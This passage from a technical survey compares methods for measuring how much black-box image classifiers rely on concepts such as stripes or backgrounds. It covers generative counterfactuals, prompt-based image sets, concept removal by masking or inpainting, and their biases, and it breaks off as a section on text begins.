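$$\mathrm{CaCE} = E\big[f(g(1, C_1, \dots, C_k, \epsilon_x)) - f(g(0, C_1, \dots, C_k, \epsilon_x))\big] .$$

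Each pair shows the same scene with and without stripes. The formula uses only the classifier's outputs, so it applies to any black box. But nobody knows $g$ for natural photographs.

The effect depends on how the images are made as well as on the classifier. For street scenes, $g$ could be the whole process that leads to a photograph with a car in it, or a program that pastes the same picture of a car onto every street. The effect also depends on the mix of scenes. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for images with both stripes and a horse-like body, and 0 otherwise. If 10% of the scenes contain a horse-like body, the effect of stripes is 0.1, and if 70% do, it is 0.7.

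Switching one concept never changes the others in this model, which is reasonable for stripes and grass but less so for age and grey hair. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* adds a causal model of the concepts, so an intervention that makes a face older could also turn its hair grey before the generator draws it. If the user knows only part of this causal model, the framework can give a range for the probability of sufficiency instead of a single value. An auditor should hold the hair fixed to test whether a classifier responds to wrinkles, but let it change to learn how the same person would be classified in 20 years.

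### Generating pairs with a variational autoencoder

Goyal and colleagues approximate $g$ with a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent code $z$, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code. The encoder gives a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code, and training keeps this distribution close to a fixed one, $p(z)$. The decoder can then make new images from codes drawn at random from $p(z)$. In the conditional version, both networks also receive the concept label $c$ and the class label $l$. In its standard form, training minimises

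$$-E_{q(z \mid x,c,l)}\big[\log p(x \mid z,c,l)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x,c,l)\,\|\,p(z)\big) ,$$

where $q$ is the encoder's distribution and KL measures how far it is from $p(z)$. The first term penalises poor reconstructions and the second penalises codes that hold a lot of information about the image. If the concept is colour, the decoder already gets it from the label, so storing it in the code too would raise the second term for no benefit. Training therefore encourages codes that describe everything except the colour, but doesn't guarantee them.

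The first of their two procedures, *Dec-CaCE*, uses only the decoder $G$. Draw a code $z_i$ at random, decode it once with the concept on and once with it off, keep the class label the same, and submit both images. The estimate from $n$ codes is

$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \big[f(G(z_i, 1, l_i)) - f(G(z_i, 0, l_i))\big] .$$

In *EncDec-CaCE*, an encoder turns a real image into a code, and a decoder rebuilds the image with the concept flipped. The user then compares the classifier's outputs on the original and rebuilt images. This works for any set of images, including those that the classifier gets wrong. Goyal and colleagues tested the method on a classifier they had trained to distinguish women from men, using faces where 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. One face with glasses scored 0.88 for "woman" and its generated copy without glasses scored 0.40, an effect of 0.48.

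That comparison sets a real photograph against a generated one, so it also includes any damage from the reconstruction. If rebuilding the face with its glasses on had already lowered the score to 0.78, then 0.10 of the 0.48 would come from the reconstruction, not the glasses. The auditor could avoid this by decoding each photograph twice, with and without the glasses, and comparing the two copies. To see how serious the problem is, she could measure the classifier's accuracy on reconstructions before changing anything in them, as O'Shaughnessy and colleagues do with their own generator.

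### How close the estimates come

Goyal and colleagues tested the procedures mainly on data where they could make the true counterfactual themselves. In the simplest dataset, each image contains one bar, whose orientation is the class and whose colour is the concept. They varied how often each colour occurred in each class, trained a classifier on each version, and measured the true effect of colour by recolouring the bars.

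For the second collection, COCO-Miniplaces, they pasted a cut-out object, such as a dog, onto photographs of bathrooms and showers. They chose two easily confused classes because, with more distinct ones, the classifiers learned to ignore the object, so its true effect was zero.

The third was CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The classifier distinguished women from men, and the concept was blonde hair. The table gives the results for three levels of bias, alongside the conditional contrast and the TCAV score.

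| Images | Share with the concept in each class | Reference effect | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | Conditional contrast | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Rooms | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
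| Rooms | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Faces | 60% / 40% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Faces | 99% / 1% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Faces | 99% / 50% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.95 |

In the first row, recolouring a bar never changes the output, yet the conditional contrast is 0.21. A classifier that used only orientation would produce almost the same contrast, since red bars are horizontal 60% of the time and green bars 40% of the time. The TCAV score of 0.76 also wrongly suggests that colour matters, though it doesn't measure the size of an effect. With the 99/1 split, the classifier does use colour, but the contrast overstates the effect by 0.42.

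Dec-CaCE was within about 0.06 of the true effect in all eight versions of the bars and rooms, while the contrast was off by 0.10 to 0.50. EncDec-CaCE was much less reliable, with errors of up to 0.35. Goyal and colleagues note that it did worse on the bars but don't explain why. Reconstruction damage may have contributed. The codes may also have kept some of the original colour, so flipping the label would have changed the colour only partly.

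For the faces, the order is reversed and EncDec-CaCE comes closest to the reference. But this reference is itself an estimate, because nobody can photograph the same celebrity with only the hair colour changed. Goyal and colleagues made the blonde and non-blonde versions with StarGAN, another image generator, and applied the EncDec-CaCE calculation to them. Both figures therefore come from the same calculation applied to different generators, and if comparing real photographs with generated ones distorts the effect, it could distort both.

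A further experiment used coloured handwritten digits. Each digit had a typical colour, and the 13 possible colours were the values of the concept. The score here is the mean absolute change in the probabilities of the ten digits. As the link between digit and colour weakened, the true effect fell from 0.094 to 0.058. Dec-CaCE fell from 0.097 to 0.061 and the corresponding contrast from 0.154 to 0.118. The quality of the generator made a difference, since estimates with a convolutional encoder were 8% to 49% closer to the truth than those with a simpler one. (The formula that Goyal and colleagues print for a concept with $N$ values divides a sum of $N-1$ terms by $N$. Taken literally, it would give a non-zero effect even for a classifier that ignored colour.)

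These results are good evidence that the approach can work, but the tests were favourable to it. The researchers biased each collection by linking the concept to the class, and they gave the generator the class label as an input. The generator therefore had direct information about the main thing it needed to hold fixed. An auditor who studies stripes may not have labels for grass, shade or camera angle. The pasted object also had the same size and position every time, which is much easier to learn than stripes that follow the shape of an animal.

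### Two checks on a generator

When the true effect is unknown, Goyal and colleagues suggest two tests that any usable generator should pass. They ran both on the coloured digits.

In the *positive-effect* check, the class itself is the concept. Changing a 3 into an 8 should greatly change the output of any reasonably accurate classifier. The highest possible score is about 0.2, because a complete switch from one digit to another changes two of the ten probabilities by 1 and leaves the other eight at 0. The actual score was 0.152, about three quarters of the maximum.

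The *null-effect* check uses a concept that can't affect the model's output. Goyal and colleagues gave each image a random label, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and treated this label as a concept. The estimated effect was 0.003, close to the correct value of zero.

Failing either check is a strong sign that the estimates are wrong, but Goyal and colleagues say that passing both doesn't mean they are right. Suppose a generator puts dry grass in 80% of its striped images and 20% of its plain ones. The classifier ignores stripes and outputs 0.9 for images with grass and 0.1 for images without. The true effect of stripes is zero, but the estimate would be $(0.8 - 0.2) \times (0.9 - 0.1) = 0.48$. This generator could still draw convincing zebras and horses, so it would pass the positive-effect check. It would also pass the null-effect check, because a random label isn't correlated with grass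 or anything else.

A more demanding test is to run a detector for dry grass on both images in each pair. If the detector finds grass more often in the striped versions, the generator is changing more than the stripes. The auditor can run this test without querying the classifier again, but only for the concepts she thinks to check.

### Writing prompts for a text-to-image model

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, guided by a prompt. The auditor can write one group of prompts that mention stripes and another that doesn't, generate images from both, and compare the black-box model's mean outputs on the two sets of images. Sample size is less of a problem than with a pool of photographs, since she can generate as many images as she needs.

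SAIA, the agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, builds its comparison sets in this way. It can work with any vision model that assigns a score to an image. The agent uses a multimodal language model (Claude Sonnet 3.5 in the experiments) to propose an attribute that the vision model may rely on, and tests the proposal by generating and editing images. Once it has reached a conclusion, it follows a fixed procedure:

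1. A separate copy of the language model writes two varied sets of prompts. Both describe the target object, but only one includes the attribute.
2. The image generator Flux.1-dev turns the prompts into images.
3. The vision model scores them.
4. If the mean scores of the two sets are too close together, the agent revises its conclusion and starts another round.

The agent usually stops after two to four rounds, and after ten at most. In one case, it first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by their educational settings. The generated images showed that the model scored bears highest when a child was playing with them, whatever the setting, which let the agent narrow its hypothesis.

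The teddy bears illustrate a general problem with prompts. Write $G(t, \epsilon)$ for the image that the generator makes from prompt $t$ and noise $\epsilon$. The comparison estimates

$$E[f(G(t_1, \epsilon))] - E[f(G(t_0, \epsilon))] ,$$

which is the effect of replacing the wording $t_0$ with $t_1$. It equals the effect of the concept only if nothing else that matters to the classifier changes with the wording. A prompt for a classroom often brings children with it, and a prompt for stripes may bring a savannah. The auditor could use the same noise for both prompts, much as Dec-CaCE uses the same code, but even one changed word can alter the composition of the whole picture. Stating the background in every prompt should help. She should also check that the generator followed the instruction, because "a zebra without stripes" may well produce a striped zebra.

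To test the agent, the researchers built 130 object-recognition models with 18 kinds of known dependency, such as on colour, background or the gender of a person in the picture. Each model combines an object detector with an attribute detector and lowers the object's score when the attribute is missing. The agent's descriptions of the dependencies improved over successive rounds and were better than those of agents that did not re-examine their conclusions. The agent also reported that CLIP recognises teachers by their classrooms, and that YOLOv8, a detector trained for autonomous driving, relies on pedestrian crossings to find pedestrians. Nobody knows what these two models actually depend on, so the evidence for the agent's accuracy comes from the constructed models, whose dependencies are simple rules.

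### Diffusion methods that need more than queries

Several recent methods use diffusion models to make counterfactual images but are unsuitable for the auditor. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) looks for a small, meaningful change that flips a prediction to another class. It follows the classifier's gradients to find the change and uses a diffusion model to filter out the noise that this kind of search introduces. The method is unsuitable because it needs gradients and because the user chooses the new class instead of the concept. It could turn a zebra into a horse without showing how much of the change in score was due to the stripes.

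*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) lets the user switch named concepts on and off while the image forms. However, its classifier is part of the generator, so the explanations apply to that classifier and not the vendor's. The auditor could still submit the resulting images to the vendor's classifier as counterfactual pairs. She would have to check them carefully, because the method is designed to preserve correlations between features and might change a second concept along with the first.

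*FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) generates images from a classifier's activations, so a user with access to those activations can strengthen or weaken a concept in them and see the result as an image. It does this by conditioning a diffusion model on the activations from the last layer that still records positions in the image.

They also found that reconstructing an image can change a classifier's prediction even when no concept has been edited. They rebuilt 10,000 ImageNet photographs from unaltered activations and gave the results to the same classifier. Its top prediction matched its prediction for the original photograph 63% of the time for ResNet50, 76% for ConvNeXt and 81% for SwinV2. An EncDec-CaCE estimate from such reconstructions would include these changes. Altering one part of a real photograph, as Russo and colleagues did, avoids most of this problem because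 the rest of the image stays the same.

### Generators that learn their own concepts

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues reverse the auditor's procedure by training a generator to find concepts that affect the classifier. Their generator makes images from two groups of independent factors, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Training looks for a generator $g$ that maximises

$$I(\alpha; Y) + \lambda\, D\big(p(g(\alpha, \beta)),\, p(x)\big) .$$

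Here $Y$ is the predicted class, and the mutual information $I(\alpha; Y)$ measures how much $\alpha$ reveals about it. $D$ measures how closely the generated images resemble real ones, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to $D$. The $\alpha$ factors therefore come to control what the classifier responds to, and the $\beta$ factors cover the remaining variation. Mutual information usually measures only correlation, but the factors here are independent by design, so O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that the mutual information equals a causal measure called information flow.

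They tried this on a classifier for handwritten 3s and 8s, with one $\alpha$ factor and seven $\beta$ factors. The $\alpha$ factor came to control the strokes that distinguish the two digits, and changing it changed the prediction. The $\beta$ factors controlled properties such as thickness and slant, and changing them did not affect the prediction. In a second test, with t-shirts, dresses and coats, randomizing an $\alpha$ factor lowered the classifier's accuracy considerably, while randomizing a $\beta$ factor had a negligible effect.

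O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prefer mutual information to an average effect such as CaCE because an average can miss complex dependence. Mutual information helps when a graded factor's effect rises and then falls. But for a yes-or-no concept and two classes, $I(\alpha; Y)$ is zero exactly when the average effect is zero, so both measures would miss effects that cancel out across scenes. They also consider a variant, $I(\alpha; Y \mid \beta)$, which would detect such effects if $\beta$ recorded the kind of scene.

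The factors have no names, so someone has to look at the images and decide what each factor means, which can be difficult. Tran, Akimoto and colleagues had this difficulty in *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation* (2021), when they applied the method to a classifier for the letters A to F. The most influential factor turned one D into a B and another D into a C.

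Their own generator gives each concept $i$ an on-off switch $\gamma_i$, which is 0 or 1, and a factor $\alpha_i$ for its form. The decoder receives the product $\gamma_i \alpha_i$, so a concept's form has no effect when the concept is absent. With three switches, the generator learned bottom, middle and right strokes. They could then explain the letter E as having a bottom stroke (otherwise it would be an F) and a middle stroke (otherwise a C), but no right stroke (otherwise a B).

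A switch could have a large effect on the prediction without representing a useful concept. Without further constraints, one switch replaced the digits 4, 7 and 9 with a 1, which changed the prediction but did not explain it. Tran and colleagues therefore added penalties for switches that alter many pixels or that both add and remove ink. One switch then controlled the top stroke that distinguishes a 7 from a 1. These penalties reintroduce some of the human choice that the method was meant to avoid, and the second suits only greyscale images.

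Tran and colleagues also report the share of inputs in each class that move to each of the other classes when a switch changes. The auditor could report the same shares for a concept she has chosen herself. She might find, for example, that removing the stripes changes the model's label from "zebra" to "horse" for most images and to "donkey" for a few, which the average fall in the zebra score would not show.

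However, she could not use either generator. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues require the gradient of each class probability, and Tran and colleagues train their generator jointly with a measure of its effect on the classifier, which would ordinarily require gradients too. Both groups also experiment on small greyscale images of digits, letters and clothes, and separating the middle stroke from the rest of an E is much easier than separating stripes from the rest of a safari photograph.

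### Searching for descriptions of a class

UNBOX, the method of Carnemolla and colleagues, also discovers concepts, but needs only output probabilities. For a chosen class, it starts with the prompt "a picture of a random object", generates an image with a diffusion model and submits it to the classifier. Write $s_t$ for the probability of the chosen class at step $t$ and $\bar s_{t-1}$ for a moving average of earlier values. The method calculates

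$$T_t = s_t - \bar s_{t-1}, \qquad I_t = \max(0,\, \tau - s_t) ,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. $T_t$ indicates whether the prompts are improving, and $I_t$ how far the current one is from the threshold. A lookup table converts the two numbers into written advice, such as to continue with small adjustments or to try a different subject. One language model uses this advice to criticise the prompt and another rewrites it. The method also takes individual words from successful prompts, generates an image from each word alone, and keeps the five words with the highest scores.

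Carnemolla and colleagues measured how similar these words were to the true class names for 30 ImageNet classes. Random words scored 0.03, while UNBOX scored 0.64 for ResNet50 and 0.49 for ViT, a transformer network. CLIPDissect, which requires the network's weights and a set of images, scored 0.77 for ResNet50 and 0.27 for ViT. UNBOX is thus competitive with methods that have far more access, but similarity to the class name is an imperfect measure. For example, UNBOX's words for "snorkel" included water and marine animals, which lower the score even if the classifier does rely on them.

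To test whether the words reveal harmful shortcuts, Carnemolla and colleagues used Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. They started the search from "a picture of a bird" and had a vision-language model describe the highest-scoring images. The descriptions included "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds. The researchers used these words to find training images where bird and background did not match, and retrained a classifier to do better on them. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 62.6% with ordinary training to 88.6%, close to the 89.9% possible with human labels for the combinations. This is good evidence that the words identified the real problem. Retraining required the training images, though, so the auditor could do only the search.

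The search is slow. Each step took about 15 seconds on two high-end graphics processors, and the limit was 1,000 steps, so one class could take just over four hours. The search also does poorly when the classifier relies on something hard to put into words. It failed for "howler monkey", which Carnemolla and colleagues attribute to subtle textures in the dense foliage behind the monkeys.

UNBOX could give the auditor candidates she would not have thought of, but it scores each word from one generated image, and a prompt for "waves" may produce a swimmer with a snorkel. To test whether water itself matters, she could generate four sets of images: snorkels in the sea, snorkels on a shop shelf, the sea without a snorkel, and the shelf without one. If the classifier relies on water whether or not a snorkel is present, it should score the sea higher than the shelf in both cases.

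## Removing a concept from real images

Instead of generating a whole scene, the auditor can edit a real photograph $x$ that has the concept. She locates the concept, hides or replaces that region to get a copy $\tilde x$, and records the change in output. The average over many photographs estimates

$$E[f(x) - f(\tilde x) \mid c(x) = 1] .$$

Removing a concept from real images measures its effect only on images that have it. The causal concept effect in the previous section averages over all scenes, so the two measures can differ even if every edit is perfect. For example, if stripes affect the model's output only when they are on horse-like bodies, removing them from zebras will have a large effect, but the average effect of stripes across all kinds of photographs will be small.

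In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) tested how far vision models depend on an object's surroundings by erasing labelled objects with an inpainting network, which fills a hole with plausible background. In 34% of cases, a model that recognised 80 kinds of everyday object gave an object a higher score when that object was erased than in at least one version of the picture where it remained but something else was erased. This happened more than 90% of the time for computer mice, although the model did very well on mice in ordinary tests.

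A second model labelled every pixel of a scene. Erasing the cars noticeably changed how well it outlined the road in 21% of images and the sidewalk in 22%. Shetty and colleagues then compared unedited photographs with and without cars. The overlap between predicted and true road was 0.86 with cars and 0.68 without, and for sidewalks it fell from 0.67 to 0.40. Scenes without cars may be harder for other reasons, but the agreement between the two tests makes it less likely that the inpainting alone caused the effect.

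### Hide and Seek, step by step

Shetty and colleagues relied on human outlines of every object. With Hide and Seek, the method of Tokas and colleagues, the user supplies only phrases and a pool of images:

1. SigLIP, the vision-language model, turns the phrase into a vector. Two corrections follow. The first subtracts the average vector of many unrelated words, because text and image vectors lie in different regions. The second adjusts the vectors of all the concepts on the user's list until they are at right angles to one another.
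2. The method retrieves the 50 images closest to the concept's vector.
3. It divides each image into square patches and compares each patch with the concept's vector. It selects the patches whose similarity exceeds $\mu + 1.5\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the patch similarities.
4. It fills the selected patches in seven ways: blur, black, white, a neutral average colour, the opposite hue, noise, and blurred noise.
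5. It keeps the filling that best removes the concept according to SigLIP. This is the one for which the change in the image's vector points most nearly in the concept's direction.
6. It submits the original and the masked copy to the black-box model and subtracts the two outputs.
7. It averages the differences, leaving out images with failed masks, and divides the average by the standard deviation of the differences.

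The auditor needs only about 100 queries per concept. In a test on a fast graphics processor, running the examined model took 6 of the 238 seconds.

The second correction in step 1 makes a concept's score depend on which other concepts are on the list. It also doesn't always help. On CelebA, it raised the method's agreement with the reference scores described below from 0.53 to 0.62 with SigLIP, but lowered it from 0.37 to 0.24 when Tokas and colleagues used CLIP instead.

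The threshold in step 3 hides about 7% of the patches, whether the concept is a necktie or the coat of a zebra that fills the frame. It will also usually find something to hide in a photograph that lacks the concept. (An appendix describes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as pooled over all of a concept's images, which would allow larger masks for larger concepts.)

The method uses SigLIP to choose the images, the region and the filling, so SigLIP's mistakes affect every step. But these choices don't use the black-box model's outputs, so the method can't pick whichever filling produces the largest drop.

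### What the division does to the score

Suppose hiding the stripes lowers the zebra score by 0.80 in half of the photographs and not at all in the rest. The mean drop and the standard deviation are both 0.40, so stripes get a score of 0.40/0.40 = 1. If hiding a patch of sky lowers the zebra score by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01, sky gets a score of 2. Sky then ranks above stripes, although its average effect is 20 times smaller.

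The score therefore measures how consistent an effect is relative to its size. Multiplied by $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.1, it is the t-statistic for testing whether the average effect is zero. Tokas and colleagues introduced the division to lower the scores of concepts that SigLIP represents poorly, because their differences vary erratically. But the variation can also be a real finding, such as when stripes matter only if the animal's head is out of the picture. Tokas and colleagues advise users to compare ranks instead of individual values, but the division changes the ranks too. An auditor should report the mean and the standard deviation separately.

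### The dispute over masked reference attributions

Tokas and colleagues tested their own method against the same reference ranking they had used to judge TCAV. For each of three fine-tuned networks, they blacked out each concept in 100 images that showed it and averaged the drop in a class's probability. They took the concept outlines from existing annotations for CelebA and from an automatic detector and segmentation model for COCO-Stuff. The table gives each method's rank correlation with these reference attributions. For post-hoc concept bottleneck models, it shows the SigLIP version, which was the best or close to the best of three versions throughout.

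| Images | Network | Hide and Seek | TCAV | Post-hoc bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ResNet18 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| CelebA | ViT | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| CelebA | ConvNeXt | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| COCO-Stuff | ResNet18 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| COCO-Stuff | ViT | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| COCO-Stuff | ConvNeXt | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

Hide and Seek ranks first in every row, but the reference favours it because both hide a region and record the drop. The figures are more useful for checking the automated steps, for example whether SigLIP finds roughly the outlined regions and whether 50 retrieved images represent the concept. By that standard, correlations of 0.26 to 0.34 on COCO-Stuff are low. The pool of images also matters. Retrieving faces from UTKFace, whose tight crops often cut off hats and necklaces, lowered the figure for ResNet18 from 0.62 to 0.46.

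To meet this objection, Tokas and colleagues ran a further experiment that needs no masked reference. They put a coloured block, with one colour for each class, into a share of the training images, and raised that share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The larger the share, the more a classifier could rely on the block and ignore everything else. A good method should then give lower scores, on average, to the real concepts. The average size of Hide and Seek's scores followed the classifiers' declining reliance on real concepts with a correlation of 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff. TCAV's correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, neither of them statistically significant, and those of the bottleneck models ranged from −0.84 to 0.71. (The text describes a correlation with accuracy on images without the block, and the table's caption a correlation with the gap between accuracy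 without and with it.)

This answers only part of the objection. It avoids the circular reference, and the other methods' scores didn't fall reliably, which does count against them. But it tests the average score over 26 or 103 concepts, while the method is meant to rank them. A method that gave the wrong concepts high scores would still pass if its scores shrank overall. Hiding random patches might also pass, because changes elsewhere won't affect a classifier that uses only the block. The researchers report no such control. They could have added the block to the list of concepts and checked whether its score rose. To test the ranking itself, they would need models that depend on several concepts to known degrees.

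### Captions and crop fields

Hide and Seek needs only a number from the model, so it also works for models that don't classify. Tokas and colleagues applied it to ten image-captioning models. For each caption, they added up the probabilities of words such as "he" and "man" and subtracted those of words such as "she" and "woman". They then hid each of 79 kinds of object and measured how this score changed. Ties were among the 20 most male-leaning objects for nine of the ten models, and toasters were for eight. Cakes were among the 20 most female-leaning objects for seven models, and hair dryers were for six.

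If the rankings were random, an object would appear in such a list for two or three models out of ten. Appearing for nine is far more than chance would explain, but one or two of the 79 objects would appear for six by luck. The patches that cover a tie also cover some collar and shirt, so the surrounding clothes may account for part of the effect.

PRUE, the other model they examined, marks crop fields in satellite images. Hiding arable land or permanent crops lowered the average predicted probability of "field", and hiding towns or inland water raised it. The pattern was similar in 14 countries. However, the average includes the hidden pixels. Hiding farmland will lower it because the farmland is no longer visible, and replacing a town with a smooth patch may raise it because the patch looks more like a field. Shetty and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the effect on the rest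 of the image.

### OCCAM: removal without a fixed list

Unlike Hide and Seek, which starts from a concept and looks for images, Russo and colleagues start from an image and use the multimodal language model Gemma 3 to name the concepts in it. The segmentation model SAM3 outlines each concept, and the method drops any that SAM3 can't locate. The inpainting model LaMa then removes the concepts one at a time, each from a fresh copy of the image. A concept's score is how much its removal lowers the classifier's output for the class predicted for the original image.

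To find general patterns across images, Russo and colleagues store their results in an *ontology*, a database of linked entities with formal rules about how they may connect. It links each image to its predicted class and its concepts, and stores the score, mask and edited picture for each concept. A query can then return the average drop for every concept in images classified as "macaw", and a language model can turn the result into a report.

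The researchers compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, which finds concept regions from a network's activations, by removing the regions each method proposed from 15,380 images. For ResNet50, removing a concept lowered the model's confidence by 47% on average with OCCAM and 44% with CE-FAM. Removing the most influential concept in each image lowered it by 94% with OCCAM and 84% with CE-FAM. The gaps were similar for the other two networks. OCCAM also found usable regions in 99.6% of images, compared with 82.0% for CE-FAM.

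Removing the whole object can easily produce a large drop, though. The comparison excluded only masks that covered at least 99% of the image, and the averages were not adjusted for mask size. The measure also counts any rise in confidence as zero, so an edit that randomly raised or lowered confidence by 10% would appear to lower it by 5% on average.

The concept names can mislead. According to a sample report, the classifier relies most on "parrot", "avian", "tropical_bird", "macaw" and "plumage", and much less on the beak or the eye. The first four refer to the whole bird, so removing any of them should produce nearly the same picture. The small effect of removing the beak suggests only that the rest of the bird is usually enough for the classifier.

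Thirty people and four language models rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well reports on five classes matched a set of images. Reports based on the ontology averaged 4.78, compared with 4.31 for reports based on plain summaries of the same evidence. The ratings don't show whether a report is true of the classifier, which would also require evidence about the classifier's behaviour.

In the last experiment, Russo and colleagues removed up to three influential concepts from each image and measured the accuracy of CLIP and SigLIP. The accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 fell from 69% to 23% after one removal and 7% after three, while SigLIP's fell from 78% to 29% after one and 14% after three. They suggest that SigLIP relies on more of the image than CLIP does. The experiment had no control in which they removed other regions of the same size, so some of the fall may come from the editing itself.

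### Fillings that change the output by themselves

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that blacking out patches of an image pushed a ResNet-50's predictions towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", whichever patches they covered. With a quarter of the image covered, the predictions had little to do with its content. When they made LIME explanations for this network with eight different fill colours, the explanations agreed with one another hardly more than random ones would. A vision transformer can avoid the problem by leaving out the covered patches, but this requires being able to change how the model runs.

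This also weakens the reference attributions of Tokas and colleagues, because they used black masks. If a network reacts to black areas as such, concepts that cover more of the image will seem more important. The outline of a mask can also reveal the class, as a black silhouette of a bicycle would. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian, 2022) shows that masks can leak class information through their shape and distort estimates of what a model relies on.

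Inpainting looks more natural but can leave artefacts of its own. Russo and colleagues checked for these with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images. They found distances of 0.76 and 1.20 on their two datasets and conclude that the drops in classifier confidence reflect the concepts and not the editing. But the distances were this low even though the edits removed entire objects and roughly halved the classifiers' confidence, so the check could easily miss artefacts that matter to a classifier.

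Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a correction for the bias that masking introduces, using only the model's class scores. One of their classifiers changed its prediction for a brain scan from "tumor" to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. To correct this, they train a linear layer to map the scores for randomly masked images to the model's predictions for the unmasked images. The auditor could fit such a layer if her interface returns a score for every class. But because the layer is trained to restore the original prediction whatever the mask covered, it might also cancel part of a concept's real effect.

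A simpler control is to move the same mask to another part of the photograph and fill it in the same way. Write $\tilde x_r$ for this copy. Subtracting its drop from the concept's drop gives

$$[f(x) - f(\tilde x)] - [f(x) - f(\tilde x_r)] = f(\tilde x_r) - f(\tilde x) ,$$

so the auditor is comparing two edited images and the original cancels out. If both edits lower the zebra score by 0.30, she has no evidence that the stripes matter more than the part she hid instead.

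She should also discard edits that failed. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, exclude images in which the removal left the concept visible, changed other content or produced obvious artefacts. Where they can, they place the same foreground on a different background, which leaves no hole to fill. They also keep only images in which the removal lowers the score by at least a set amount. That suits their study, which follows a cue's influence through a network's layers, but it would exaggerate an estimate of the concept's average effect.

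### Concepts without a region, and concepts that share one

Age, lighting and artistic style affect the whole image, so they can't be removed by cutting out a region. Tokas and colleagues name lighting and happiness as concepts that their method can't handle. It still returns a score for any phrase, and one of their examples is "blurry" for the class "skateboard". For the class "volleyball", OCCAM reported "youth" as one of SigLIP's main concepts. Removing "youth" from a photograph presumably meant removing a young person, so the score could just as well reflect the effect of "player" or "arms". For concepts like these, the auditor needs an image editor that changes the attribute but keeps the person, or a pair of generated images.

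Even a concept with a clear location in an image shares that location with other concepts, so hiding a smile also hides lipstick and perhaps a moustache. Removing an object can also change the meaning of what remains. Shetty and colleagues found that erasing plants from their pots affected the model's outline of the pot in 50% of cases, often because the model then mistook the pot for a trash can. They consider this mistake reasonable because an empty pot looks like a trash can.

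### Concepts that back each other up

Removing a concept barely changes a model's output if another concept can take its place, as with the zebra's stripes and mane. This happened with PRUE, a model that uses two images of the same land, one from planting season and one from harvest. When Tokas and colleagues hid "complex cultivation" in one image, the output barely changed, but when they hid it in both, the output fell a lot. They conclude that PRUE has learned that such land looks different in the two seasons. A simpler explanation is that either image provides enough evidence on its own.

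To detect such cases, the auditor can remove two concepts separately and together. If $d_A$, $d_B$ and $d_{AB}$ are the three drops, she calculates

$$d_{AB} - d_A - d_B .$$

A clearly positive value means the concepts can substitute for each other, and a negative value means their effects overlap, as they would if the model needed both. Twenty concepts form 190 pairs, and a concept may have more than one substitute. The minimal sets of Canizales and colleagues cover larger groups but require the model's activations. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) supports this kind of measure with a test on a text classifier. The test recovered the planted structure when two invented words were interchangeable, but not when one word alone decided the answer or when both words were needed.

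### Attribution to a region chosen by meaning

Removing a concept in this way is a form of feature attribution in which the feature is a region, and a person's choice of concept determines the region. In the notation for Shapley values, let $R$ be the pixels that show the concept and $N$ all the pixels, and let $v(S)$ be the output when the pixels in $S$ stay visible and the chosen filling replaces the rest. The removal score is then

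$$v(N) - v(N \setminus R) ,$$

which is the contribution of $R$ when it comes last in the order. A Shapley value would also count what the region contributes when other parts are hidden. If stripes and a mane were each enough to raise the output from 0 to 1, each would get a removal score of 0 but a Shapley value of 1/2. However, calculating the Shapley value requires images in which only the stripes or only the mane is visible. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) found that an inpainter which could delete an object realistically failed when it had to invent a background around one. It filled the space with pieces of the object, such as feathers and beaks.

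The method uses the word "smile" to choose which pixels to hide, but hiding them removes everything else in that region too, so the model's output may change for reasons other than the smile. The auditor can test whether the smile itself matters by also hiding the mouth in faces that aren't smiling. If the output falls by 0.30 for smiling faces and 0.25 for the others, most of the drop comes from covering a mouth, and at most 0.05 can be attributed to the smile.

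## Changing one concept in a text

A smile at least has a place in a photograph. A complaint about service can run through a whole restaurant review, and the auditor can't blur it out. Take this invented review:

> The soup was wonderful and the room was charming, but our waiter ignored us for half an hour. We left no tip.

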